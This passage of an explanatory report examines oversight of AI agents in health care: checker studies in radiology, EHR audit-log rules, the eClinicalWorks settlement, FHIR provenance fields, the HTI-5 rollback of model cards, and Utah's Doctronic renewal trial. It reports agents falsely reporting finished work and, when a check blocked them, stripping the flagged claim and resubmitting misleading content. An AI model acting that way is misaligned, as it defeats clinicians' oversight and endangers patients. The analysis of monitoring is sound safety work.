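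Ghafouri's judges reviewed completed runs, whereas a check before each action can prevent an error but can also block correct work. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks at the Charité hospital in Berlin, using invented patients and documents. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared material for cancer conferences and updated the status of follow-up scans.

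There were 48 cases, and for 43 of them the team also made a version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter naming the wrong side of the body. Each agent worked through all 91 versions once in each of three setups. The first setup had only the ordinary limits on access and format, the second added 11 fixed rules, and the third also added an LLM checker. When a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice.

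In one case, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in the main arteries of the lungs, and nothing in the record indicated that anyone had told the treating doctor. The record also held a chest X-ray report from the day before, which described fluid around the lung that someone had already reported by phone. The agent GLM-5.3 correctly wrote that nobody had communicated the clot, but it listed the fluid as a communicated finding of the CT scan, so a reader might have concluded that the doctor already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because its source belonged to a different examination. The agent deleted the line and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot in person. Without the checks, the same agent had left out that request.

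The main outcome was the share of runs with a high-severity error, one that could have immediate consequences for the patient's care. Averaged across the agents, this share was 19.4% with neither check, 16.7% with rules, and 13.2% with rules and the LLM checker. Together, the two checks reduced the rate by about a third. The reduction from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. Without checks, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

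These checks removed only a third of the errors, while Ghafouri's caught 97%. The studies differ in many ways, and one counts errors detected while the other counts errors left after the agent has had a chance to fix them. But the main reason is probably where the errors came from. Ghafouri's agent contradicted a correct record, so a checker with access to the record could find the contradiction. In Berlin, the misleading statement was in the record itself. The agents had usually read the document containing it, and 58% of the false statements they wrote in these cases cited that document as their source. An order based on the false diabetes diagnosis in London could likewise pass a check against the patient's record.

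Using a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't reduce errors further for the two agents with which the team tried it. The team suggests marking statements that conflict with another source and asking a person to confirm before the agent closes a task. That would direct human attention to the part of the work that software can't verify.

Together, the two checks blocked 595 actions, of which 191 would have been errors, so about two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. Half of the unnecessary blocks made by the rules came from one rule, which rejected any status claim for which the team hadn't defined a check. The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed correctly, because an agent can revise an entry in seconds or minutes without bothering anyone. This is a good reason to send a warning to the agent first, and to a clinician only if the problem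 remains.

Blocking an agent's action carries two risks, however. The agent may change just enough to get past the check. In 41 of the 170 runs with a justified block, a high-severity error remained, for example because the agent removed the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. The agent may also give up. In one run, the check unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the agent finished by asking for clarification without saving the summary. The run counted as free of high-severity errors, but someone would still have had to write the summary.

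More than half of the high-severity errors (55%) arose when the agent reported that it had finished. A hospital that checks only orders would miss these errors, including every false completion. The Berlin team treated the completion report as another action to check. In an EHR, the software could withhold the message "potassium ordered" until it had found the order in the record.

### What a hospital would have to keep

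An ordinary audit log might show that someone opened a patient's potassium result at 10:15 and that an order followed at 10:16. Neither the rules nor the judges in these studies could work from that. To check the potassium order, or to investigate it later, a hospital would need to keep:

- the doctor's request in its original wording, saved before the agent starts, so that a missing order can be noticed
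- each search the agent made and the response it received
- the order exactly as the agent sent it, the EHR's reply, and what the record contained afterwards
- the agent's final report to the doctor
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the dosing protocol and the checker
- every warning and blocked attempt, and what the agent changed in response.

*MedHarnessBench* (2026), which combines tasks from several health care tests, records separately what the agent proposed, what the system carried out and what the evaluator concluded. If a hospital merged these into one entry, an investigator couldn't tell an order that the agent never sent from one that the EHR rejected or a checker stopped. Even separate records wouldn't show that the EHR had accepted an order and then failed to deliver it, as happened in Spokane.

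The responses need to be saved as the agent saw them. A laboratory may correct a result an hour later, and a judge that looks it up again would blame the agent for a number that matched the record at the time. The software around the agent may also shorten what the EHR returns. In *PhysicianBench*, it cuts any response longer than 10,000 characters and tells the agent to narrow its search. If the potassium result was in the part that was cut, the agent never read it, and investigators should examine the search and the cutoff as well as the model.

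For an agent that operates the screen, the equivalent evidence is its screenshots and clicks. These are harder for a program to check, so the hospital might also read the order back from the record in structured form. Agents in the study by Bedi and colleagues could keep notes for later steps because they couldn't see the whole task at once. The hospital should save such notes too, since the agent may have miscopied a number that was correct in the EHR.

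## The eClinicalWorks settlement and the rules on what record software must log and disclose

A hospital can trace an agent's order only if its EHR keeps an accurate log. In 2017, the US government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest EHR vendors, had sold software that did not keep one. The company and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

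The central issue in the case was the software's certification. A 2009 law offered doctors and hospitals federal money for adopting EHRs, as long as the software met criteria set by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). To get a product certified, a vendor attests that it meets the criteria, and an independent body tests it.

One criterion required software to be able to retrieve any standardized drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software, which allowed the software to pass without that ability.

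According to the government, the audit log also failed to record users' actions accurately, and in some situations the software didn't reliably record imaging orders or check for drug interactions. HIT Consultant (2017) includes laboratory orders among those not reliably recorded, and reports an allegation that the company left urgent faults uncorrected for months or years.

An unreliable audit log makes the other faults harder to prove. If a scan never happens and the log shows no order, an investigator would normally conclude that the doctor forgot to place one. But when the log may be wrong, the software could have lost both the order and the evidence of it.

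### From a jail clinic to a federal case

Brendan Delaney, a software technician (not the London GP of the same name), brought the lawsuit. New York City hired him in 2010 to help install eClinicalWorks at Rikers Island, a large jail complex. The press investigation *Death by a Thousand Clicks* summarizes his complaint. Prescribed drugs were missing from patients' lists, while discontinued ones appeared as current. The software sometimes showed one patient's drugs next to a doctor's note about another patient. About 30,000 prescriptions in 2010 lacked proper start and stop dates.

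Delaney sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who makes a false claim for federal funds or causes someone else to make one. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, and the government can take over the case, as it did here. Delaney received about $30 million, or 19% of the total.

The law applied to eClinicalWorks because it covers those who cause others to make false claims. The company's customers applied for the federal payments, and to qualify they had to be using certified software. If eClinicalWorks had obtained its certification falsely, its customers' claims were false too, even though the doctors who made them may not have known. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought this was the first settlement of its kind with an EHR vendor (*DOJ's $155M Settlement with Electronic Health Record Vendor*,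 2017).

Under this argument, the government didn't have to show that a missing order had harmed a particular patient, a task that took VA's reviewers hundreds of hours in Spokane. But the act punishes false claims rather than bad design, so the argument would apply to a design like Cerner's unknown queue only if the vendor had also misrepresented it to the government or a certifier.

The company and three of its founders shared liability for $154.92 million under the settlement, which was reached without a court determining liability. Three people who had built the software also paid, a developer $50,000 and two project managers $15,000 each. The total covers more than the software faults, because the settlement also included allegations that the company paid customers kickbacks to promote its product.

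This route is hard to rely on for catching errors. Seven years passed between Delaney's hiring and the settlement, and the case depended on an insider who understood the software and a certification criterion that covered the faults.

### Five years of supervision

The company also signed the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2017), which set out how it had to handle faults for the next five years. The agreement defines a patient safety issue as any defect, design flaw, usability problem or other condition in the software that reasonably presents a material risk of harm. Under that definition, a vendor couldn't exclude something like the unknown queue by arguing that it "was not a bug", as Oracle's Mike Sicilia did.

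Employees had to report possible safety issues immediately to a compliance officer, who reported directly to the chief executive and could not work under the company's top lawyer or finance chief. A committee met monthly to oversee the search for root causes. Each year, executives and the leaders of the usability, safety and certification teams had to certify in writing that their departments had complied, or explain why they couldn't.

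The company had to notify customers promptly of safety issues and keep a full list of them on its customer website. Each entry gave the nature of the issue, the date, what the company was doing about it and what users should do in the meantime. An outside organization assessed the company's quality controls and reported to the inspector general twice a year. Customers could get updated software free, or move their data to a competitor without penalty.

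The list of known issues would be especially useful to hospitals that use AI agents. A vendor that hears from 50 hospitals can tell whether the model is at fault for an odd potassium order, which a hospital that sees only one such order can't do. The other hospitals need to know about the fault the same week. However, the agreement bound only eClinicalWorks, and only for those five years.

### What a certified log must contain

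The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, writes the certification criteria. The criterion on audit logs requires software to record actions in a way that supports "forensic reconstruction of the sequence of changes" to a patient's chart, according to ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance*. In practice, an entry identifies the user, the patient, the type of action and the time. The software must also log changes to users' privileges, prevent anyone from altering the log through the software, and detect tampering.

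The 2025 edition of ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* also requires a synchronized clock. This matters more with agents because an agent can read a result and place an order within the same second, and an investigator may have to match the EHR's log against the agent vendor's log.

A related criterion on audit reports requires that users be able to sort the log. ONC originally wanted certified software to record how long each access lasted, but dropped that requirement. A certified log therefore doesn't have to show how long a doctor looked at an agent's draft before signing it, which would have been useful evidence of automation bias.

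Certification is voluntary and applies to a product that a vendor submits, usually the EHR. An agent from another company can work in a certified EHR without a certified log of its own. The EHR would log the agent's order, but not what the agent did beforehand in other software.

The second set of rules comes from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, medical practices and the contractors that handle patient data for them, whether or not their software is certified. Two of its duties bear directly on agents:

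- Under unique user identification, an organization must "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity".
- Under audit controls, it must have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic patient data.

Because the rule uses the word "examine", keeping a log that nobody reads isn't enough. But the rule doesn't list what a log must contain or settle whether an agent needs its own identity. It defines a user as a "person or entity with authorized access", and an agent is clearly not a person and may not be an entity. Still, a hospital can hardly track user identity if a doctor and an agent share a user name, so the safer reading is that the agent needs its own account.

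HHS has proposed stricter security rules, but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) reports that HHS took the final version off its current regulatory agenda, which delays it until at least July 2027. The association, which represents EHR vendors, objects that the proposal would tie passwords and encryption to outside standards without naming them.

### One potassium order in three logs

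Suppose that the agent in the potassium example, acting on a request from a fictional Dr. Lee, reads the result at 10:15 and places the 200 mEq order at 10:16 without waiting for sign-off. The contents of the log depend on how the hospital has set up the agent's access.

| Design | Entry at 10:15 | Entry at 10:16 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the doctor's login | Dr. Lee viewed the potassium result | Dr. Lee ordered 200 mEq of potassium |
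| The agent has its own account | Potassium agent viewed the potassium result | Potassium agent ordered 200 mEq of potassium |
| The agent has its own account and acts for a named person | Potassium agent, for Dr. Lee, viewed the potassium result | Potassium agent, for Dr. Lee, ordered 200 mEq of potassium |

The first log is misleading because it appears to show a doctor who looked up a potassium level and then typed an extra zero. An investigator might become suspicious, but only if someone checked and found that Dr. Lee was in surgery at 10:16 or that the order came from a server rather than a computer on the ward.

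A shared login makes the other two errors even harder to detect. If the agent orders potassium for the wrong patient, the log shows Dr. Lee reading one chart and placing an order in another, which doctors do routinely. After a false completion, the log shows that Dr. Lee viewed a potassium result and ordered nothing. It would look the same if a doctor had decided the patient didn't need potassium.

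If the agent has its own account, the software logs its actions separately from the doctor's, so an investigator can see that it read one patient's result and then placed an order for another. The hospital can also restrict the account to certain drugs, or shut it off without locking out any doctors. Certified software logs changes to privileges, so an investigator could also find out when the hospital gave the agent the right to place orders. But if 50 doctors use the agent, the log for its account doesn't show which of them made the request.

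The name in the third log can still mislead, because the entry shows whose authority the agent used, but not whether that person knew about the order. For example, a routine that a doctor sets up in March may run in the doctor's name in August, while the doctor is on vacation. If a doctor approves the agent's draft, the log needs a separate entry for the sign-off. Otherwise the doctor's name may replace the agent's, making the third log as misleading as the first.

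### Recording who asked and who acted

FHIR already has a place for most of this. Its AuditEvent is a security log entry, which the record server usually writes when something happens. Its Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from and can accompany the data to another hospital. For the potassium order, the main fields could contain the following:

| FHIR field | Content for the potassium order |
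|---|---|
| Provenance.target | The order for 200 mEq |
| Provenance.recorded | The time at which the system made the record |
| Provenance.agent.who | The AI agent, registered as a device |
| Provenance.agent.onBehalfOf | Dr. Lee |
| Provenance.entity | The potassium result and the dosing protocol |
| AuditEvent.action | Create |
| AuditEvent.agent, first entry | The AI agent |
| AuditEvent.agent, second entry | Dr. Lee, marked as the requestor |
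| AuditEvent.outcome | Success |

In FHIR, "agent" means anyone or anything that took part in an event, including the doctor. Provenance can also give each participant a type. If Dr. Lee had signed a draft, the record could list the AI agent as author and Dr. Lee as verifier, which would describe what happened better than a signature alone.

The AuditEvent is more trustworthy than the Provenance record because the server writes it based on what it received. The agent's own software may write the Provenance record, and an agent that falsely reports an order could also misreport where its data came from. The name of the person behind the agent should therefore come from the access token that the hospital issued. OAuth, the system behind these tokens, has an extension that puts the names of both the user and the program acting for the user in one token.

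HL7, the organization that maintains FHIR, has also been developing a guide called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. It uses a label to mark content asserted by AI and describes how to attach details of the model. Free text such as "generated by Annie AI", the wording in the London case, would be hard to search for reliably. With a standard label, a practice that found one invented diagnosis could pull up every other entry from the same tool.

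If a clinician rewrites half of an AI draft, it is unclear whether the entry should still be labeled AI-made. Another hospital's software may also drop the label when it imports the entry. It would be safer to keep the label and record the clinician's edit as a second event.

Software can also support a field that nobody fills in. The third version of the national data set that certified software exchanges has only two provenance fields, the author's organization and a time stamp. An order from Dr. Lee and one from the potassium agent could have identical entries in those fields.

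ONC will probably have to address this. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC writes that it wants future FHIR requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions", and mentions Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. When ONC writes rules for programs that change records, it could require the server to log both the program and the person the program acts for. That would be much easier than adding the requirement after hospitals have connected hundreds of agents.

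### What the third log still leaves out

Even the best of the three logs doesn't show whether the model made an arithmetic error, an administrator mistyped the protocol, or a decimal point was lost. In each case, the entry shows that the potassium agent ordered 200 mEq on Dr. Lee's behalf.

The missing facts are ones that no standard log has to keep, although FHIR could store or point to all of them:

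| Fact | What a standard log shows | Where FHIR could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The account's name | The version field of the device record that describes the agent |
| Prompt and other instructions | Nothing | A stored document that the Provenance record lists as a source |
| Data the agent read | That the account opened a result | A link to the exact version of that result |
| Tool responses | Nothing about tools outside the EHR | A stored document, linked in the same way |

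If the administrator made the mistake, the prompt would contain the wrong protocol. The tool responses would show whether a dose calculator returned 20 or 200. If the prompt and the tool responses were both right, the investigator could find the missing decimal point by comparing the message the model produced with the one that reached the server.

Prompts and responses contain patient data, so a hospital that keeps them must protect them as carefully as the chart, and a single task may generate more text than the order it produces. The agent's vendor may already keep these records to fix its own faults. If so, the hospital needs a contract that gives it access to them and stops the vendor from deleting them after a month. Lawyers for an injured patient may also want them.

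### Thirty-one facts about each tool

A log records only one event, so an investigator who has identified the model version still needs to find out what the vendor knew about that version. For a while, federal rules required vendors to disclose some of this. The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) set new certification criteria for decision support, and vendors had to comply by the end of 2024.

HTI-1 covered "predictive" decision support, which ONC defines broadly. eClinicalWorks' *Certified EHR Technology* paraphrases the definition as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. The same page includes a summary, also required by HTI-1, of how the company manages the risks of such tools.

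If a vendor supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software, it had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Informally, people called the list a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, groups the facts roughly as follows:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
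- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Older rules had already required a few basic facts, such as the developer and the funding source. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the new information had to be in plain language and accessible to users from within the software, for instance through a link.

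An agent that drafts a potassium order for a doctor to approve makes a recommendation, so it would probably have met the definition. The definition fits less well when an agent places the order itself, because the agent then makes the decision instead of supporting one. Yet a hospital needs these facts more when nobody reviews each order.

The duty also covered only those EHR tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought an agent from another company, or built one itself, might have had no card for it.

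### The dispute over removing them

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, one of them to eliminate the model cards. The cuts included multifactor authentication and audit reports, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. Federal rules might then not have required certified software to keep the kind of log that eClinicalWorks allegedly failed to keep, though HIPAA would still have applied to the software's customers.

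ONC dropped its proposal to remove the logging requirements. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, that the proposal covered all 13 privacy and security criteria and that most commenters opposed removing them. Hospitals and practices feared that they would have to verify the features themselves and that vendors would drop some to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract.

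The final rule, which ONC released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, vendors of predictive tools will no longer have to display the source facts or keep them up to date, and certification audits will no longer cover how vendors monitor a model whose performance drifts. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the HTI-1 duties formally remain until then.

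ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. According to Gayed, ONC added that the requirements affected a fairly small group of developers and that it hadn't seen benefits to justify their cost. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several changes in the final rule but didn't single out the cards.

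HHS expects savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. It is roughly the present value of $108.1 million a year, continuing forever and discounted at 7%:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

A large majority of commenters on the model cards wanted to keep them. According to Nonalgorithmic, some pointed out that the cards were mainly for the teams that buy, approve and monitor a hospital's software, rather than for doctors on shift. Those teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, so the discrimination rules are the only federal minimum standard for them.

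The critics have the better argument about who reads the cards, because evidence that clinicians ignored them doesn't show that safety teams did too. ONC kept the security criteria after hearing that buyers couldn't easily check such features themselves, and a small hospital is no better able to check what data a model learned from. The reason for keeping those criteria also seems to apply to the way a vendor explains its AI, though Gayed sees a principled difference between the two.

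ONC has a stronger case when it questions whether the cards worked. They had been mandatory for less than two years and covered only some tools. They also described a product in general, so an investigator could not use them to explain a particular wrong order. A shorter list that included the current model version, the known faults and the date of the last change might have been cheaper to produce and more useful to an investigator.

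Hospitals can still ask for all 31 facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again at every model update. It also advises them to keep records of how often staff reverse an AI's output. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human review the figure was 84%. If reviewers only added approvals, they overturned 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't approved:

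22 ÷ 38 ≈ 58%

A record of only the final decisions would have shown an 84% approval rate and no sign of a problem with the AI. An EHR that overwrites an agent's draft with the doctor's signed version likewise removes the evidence of any errors in the draft.

HTI-5 also changes how ONC checks the remaining criteria. Gayed reports that vendors no longer need formal annual plans for testing their software in real use and that, instead of submitting laboratory usability tests, they can attest that they followed safety-focused design. The eClinicalWorks case suggests that passing a test proves less than it seems to, but attestation relies even more on the vendor's word. A whistleblower could at least use Delaney's argument against a vendor that lied in its attestation.

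That argument will be much harder to make about a model's training data or known limits once vendors no longer have to disclose them for certification. A hospital that receives a false description of an agent would probably have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and a small practice may have signed the vendor's contract without negotiating the terms.

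## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

A state has more bargaining power than a small practice, and Utah has used some of it to set terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The agreement is between Doctronic, which charges $4 per renewal, the state's licensing division, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The terms are public in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. Utah announced the trial on January 6, 2026.

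The agreement allows the AI to send renewals to a pharmacy without a clinician approving each one, but only after a first phase in which a physician approves them all. The trial was still in that phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So far, the trial has shown more about how a state can write accountability rules in advance than about how the AI performs on its own.

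### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

Doctronic's original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may renew a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the list contains no injectables. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

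A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
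4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If the case is complex, contradictory or worrying, it goes to a physician.

The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

These steps protect well against two of the errors in the potassium example. The AI has no dose to calculate, and a patient who has photographed their own bottle is hard to confuse with someone else. The remaining danger is that the old prescription was right when a doctor wrote it but no longer is.

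### A dispensing record instead of a chart

The AI could detect such a change more easily if it could read the patient's EHR. In its *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says a dispensing record may lack kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's drugs mostly treat.

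The office nevertheless recommended against requiring access to the EHR for renewals. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on the dispensing history alone, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills without looking closely at each chart. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help. The office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note why those who decline do so.

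The comparison with existing practice is only partly fair, because a human who skips the chart can still open it when something seems odd, and an emergency refill is meant to supply a patient until a doctor is available.

The office also argued, not quite correctly, that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which would make the chart less important. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) names two drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. In its own memo, the office proposed requiring current laboratory values before Doctronic renews certain blood thinners.

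### Who answers for a renewal on paper

Utah set aside three kinds of rules. The licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful conduct, the category that covers practicing without a license. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. It exempted the AI from the telehealth rule that requires a provider to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Federal privacy law, which Utah can't waive, may still entitle patients to a copy of what the company holds.

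The second waiver fits poorly with the state's public explanation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician's name appears on every refill, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". A patient may be able to sue that physician. But once the AI works alone, the physician may have done nothing except allow their name to be used, and the division has promised not to take action against their license for that. The waiver covers only being named, so a physician who reviews a renewal carelessly can probably still be disciplined.

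The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the company tried to limit that right in its terms of service. According to the office's memo, under those terms Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", there was no doctor–patient relationship, and damages were capped at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Someone who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200. The office proposed removing all three provisions for renewals.

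The program's FAQ now states that participating companies can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But according to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 that Doctronic's terms still denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The company may have changed its terms since then. If it hasn't, the right to sue that the agreement preserves could be worth very little.

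Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The signed agreement doesn't mention insurance, but the FAQ requires companies to insure against AI-related claims or self-insure. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, so an injured patient would depend on a young company's finances. A policy also settles only who pays once someone is found responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out the company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

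### When the physicians step back

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered in the signed agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The office has since tightened the first phase. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance. Prescriptions for allergy pills therefore cannot qualify the AI to renew blood thinners.

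The groups may still be too broad. If they match the nine classes in the original list, the cardiovascular group contains about 40 drugs. Reviewers could see 250 renewals of common cholesterol and blood pressure pills, and the whole group could advance although they had seen hardly any patients on the riskier drugs. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%:

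3 ÷ 250 = 0.012

The agreement also lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds that the AI must meet. The office therefore has to decide after seeing the results what counts as good enough.

### What 97% agreement means

The results of the first five months look good. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Out of 100 recommendations:

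91 accepted by the first physician + 6 accepted only by the second = 97

This method can only raise the score, because the second physician reviewed the cases where the first had doubts but not the 91 where the first had agreed with the AI. Any errors the first physician missed were counted as agreements, and the experiments on automation bias suggest there could be some. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't notice a test result missing from that information.

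The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and the physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would make the service more useful, but the version that later works alone would be less cautious than the one the physicians reviewed. The agreement doesn't explicitly require another full review after such a change.

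At the launch, the company had cited a higher figure, a 99.2% match with clinicians' decisions. According to its proposal to the state, that number came from a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The figure measures how often treatment plans matched, so it has little bearing on renewals, where the main question is whether an old plan still suits the patient.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained newer data, covering January through September, which KUER published in October. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. The 72% probably leaves out requests that never reached a decision. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all 13 were among the roughly 600 completed requests, the rate was a little over 2%.

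A safety concern isn't an injury, and in the first phase the physicians could stop these renewals. In the third phase, most would go through. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions at the same rate, and physicians review a tenth of them:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200 renewals with a safety concern

200 × 0.10 = 20 that a physician would review

The other 180 would reach patients without any physician at the company having looked at them.

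The company also reports no adverse events. One would expect this of a reasonably safe service after fewer than 600 renewals, all reviewed in advance, but the company's count depends on patients telling it when something goes wrong. The state has begun its own review of the figures with ten volunteer clinicians.

Outside security researchers also tested Doctronic's AI. In a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", meaning deliberate attempts to manipulate the system. The office responds that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits block controlled substances. This is a reasonable answer for patients who use the service honestly, but it is less reassuring about people who want a drug they shouldn't have, since many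 drugs on the list are dangerous even though they aren't controlled.

### The medical board learns from the news

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' licenses, had no part in approving the trial. Its chair told the Associated Press that members learned of it from news reports (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state on April 20 to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

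The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They also complained that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was "participating in the process as designed" (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

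The state's main argument holds only for the first phase, but the board was worried about what comes after it. In June, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were still reviewing renewals but objected to the plan to end that review. It wrote that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to work independently.

The objections had some effect. The office removed the headache drug butalbital and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that its memo had singled out after criticism from board members. It also set up a working group with the medical board, which now sees new proposals before approval.

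### An unsafe renewal

In a hypothetical case, a patient with heart failure takes spironolactone and lisinopril. Both drugs are on Doctronic's list, and both can raise potassium. A blood test at her clinic shows that her kidney function has worsened and her potassium is 5.9 mEq/L, well above normal. Her doctor records a decision to stop the spironolactone, but she never gets the message. Ten days later, she asks Doctronic for another 90 days of spironolactone.

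Her bottle is genuine, and Surescripts shows no newer prescription. She reports no side effects and says she recently had a blood test but doesn't know the result. The AI notes that she takes both drugs, but doctors often prescribe them together for heart failure, and it recommends renewal.

In the first phase, a Doctronic physician could stop this by asking for the test result. If the physician didn't ask, the renewal would go out and count as a case in which the physician agreed with the AI.

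The pharmacist would have the next chance to catch the error. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, which the AI can't do. But a blood pressure reading doesn't reveal high potassium, and the pharmacist may not have the clinic's results either.

In the second phase, a physician would review the prescription after it had gone out. The agreement sets no deadline for this review, although the state promised the board in a letter that it would happen "soon after". In the third phase, each renewal would have at least a 90% chance of getting no physician review. Doctronic also promises that an LLM judge will read every conversation, but that judge would have no more information than Ghafouri's judges had when they saw only the final answer.

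The patient's own doctor might not find out until the next appointment, because the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to notify the original prescriber. If the patient's heart rhythm became abnormal before then, an emergency department would find the high potassium and stop the drug. The prescription carries a physician's name, so the staff would probably take the renewal for an ordinary prescribing mistake. The agreement gives them no role in reporting the error to Doctronic or the state.

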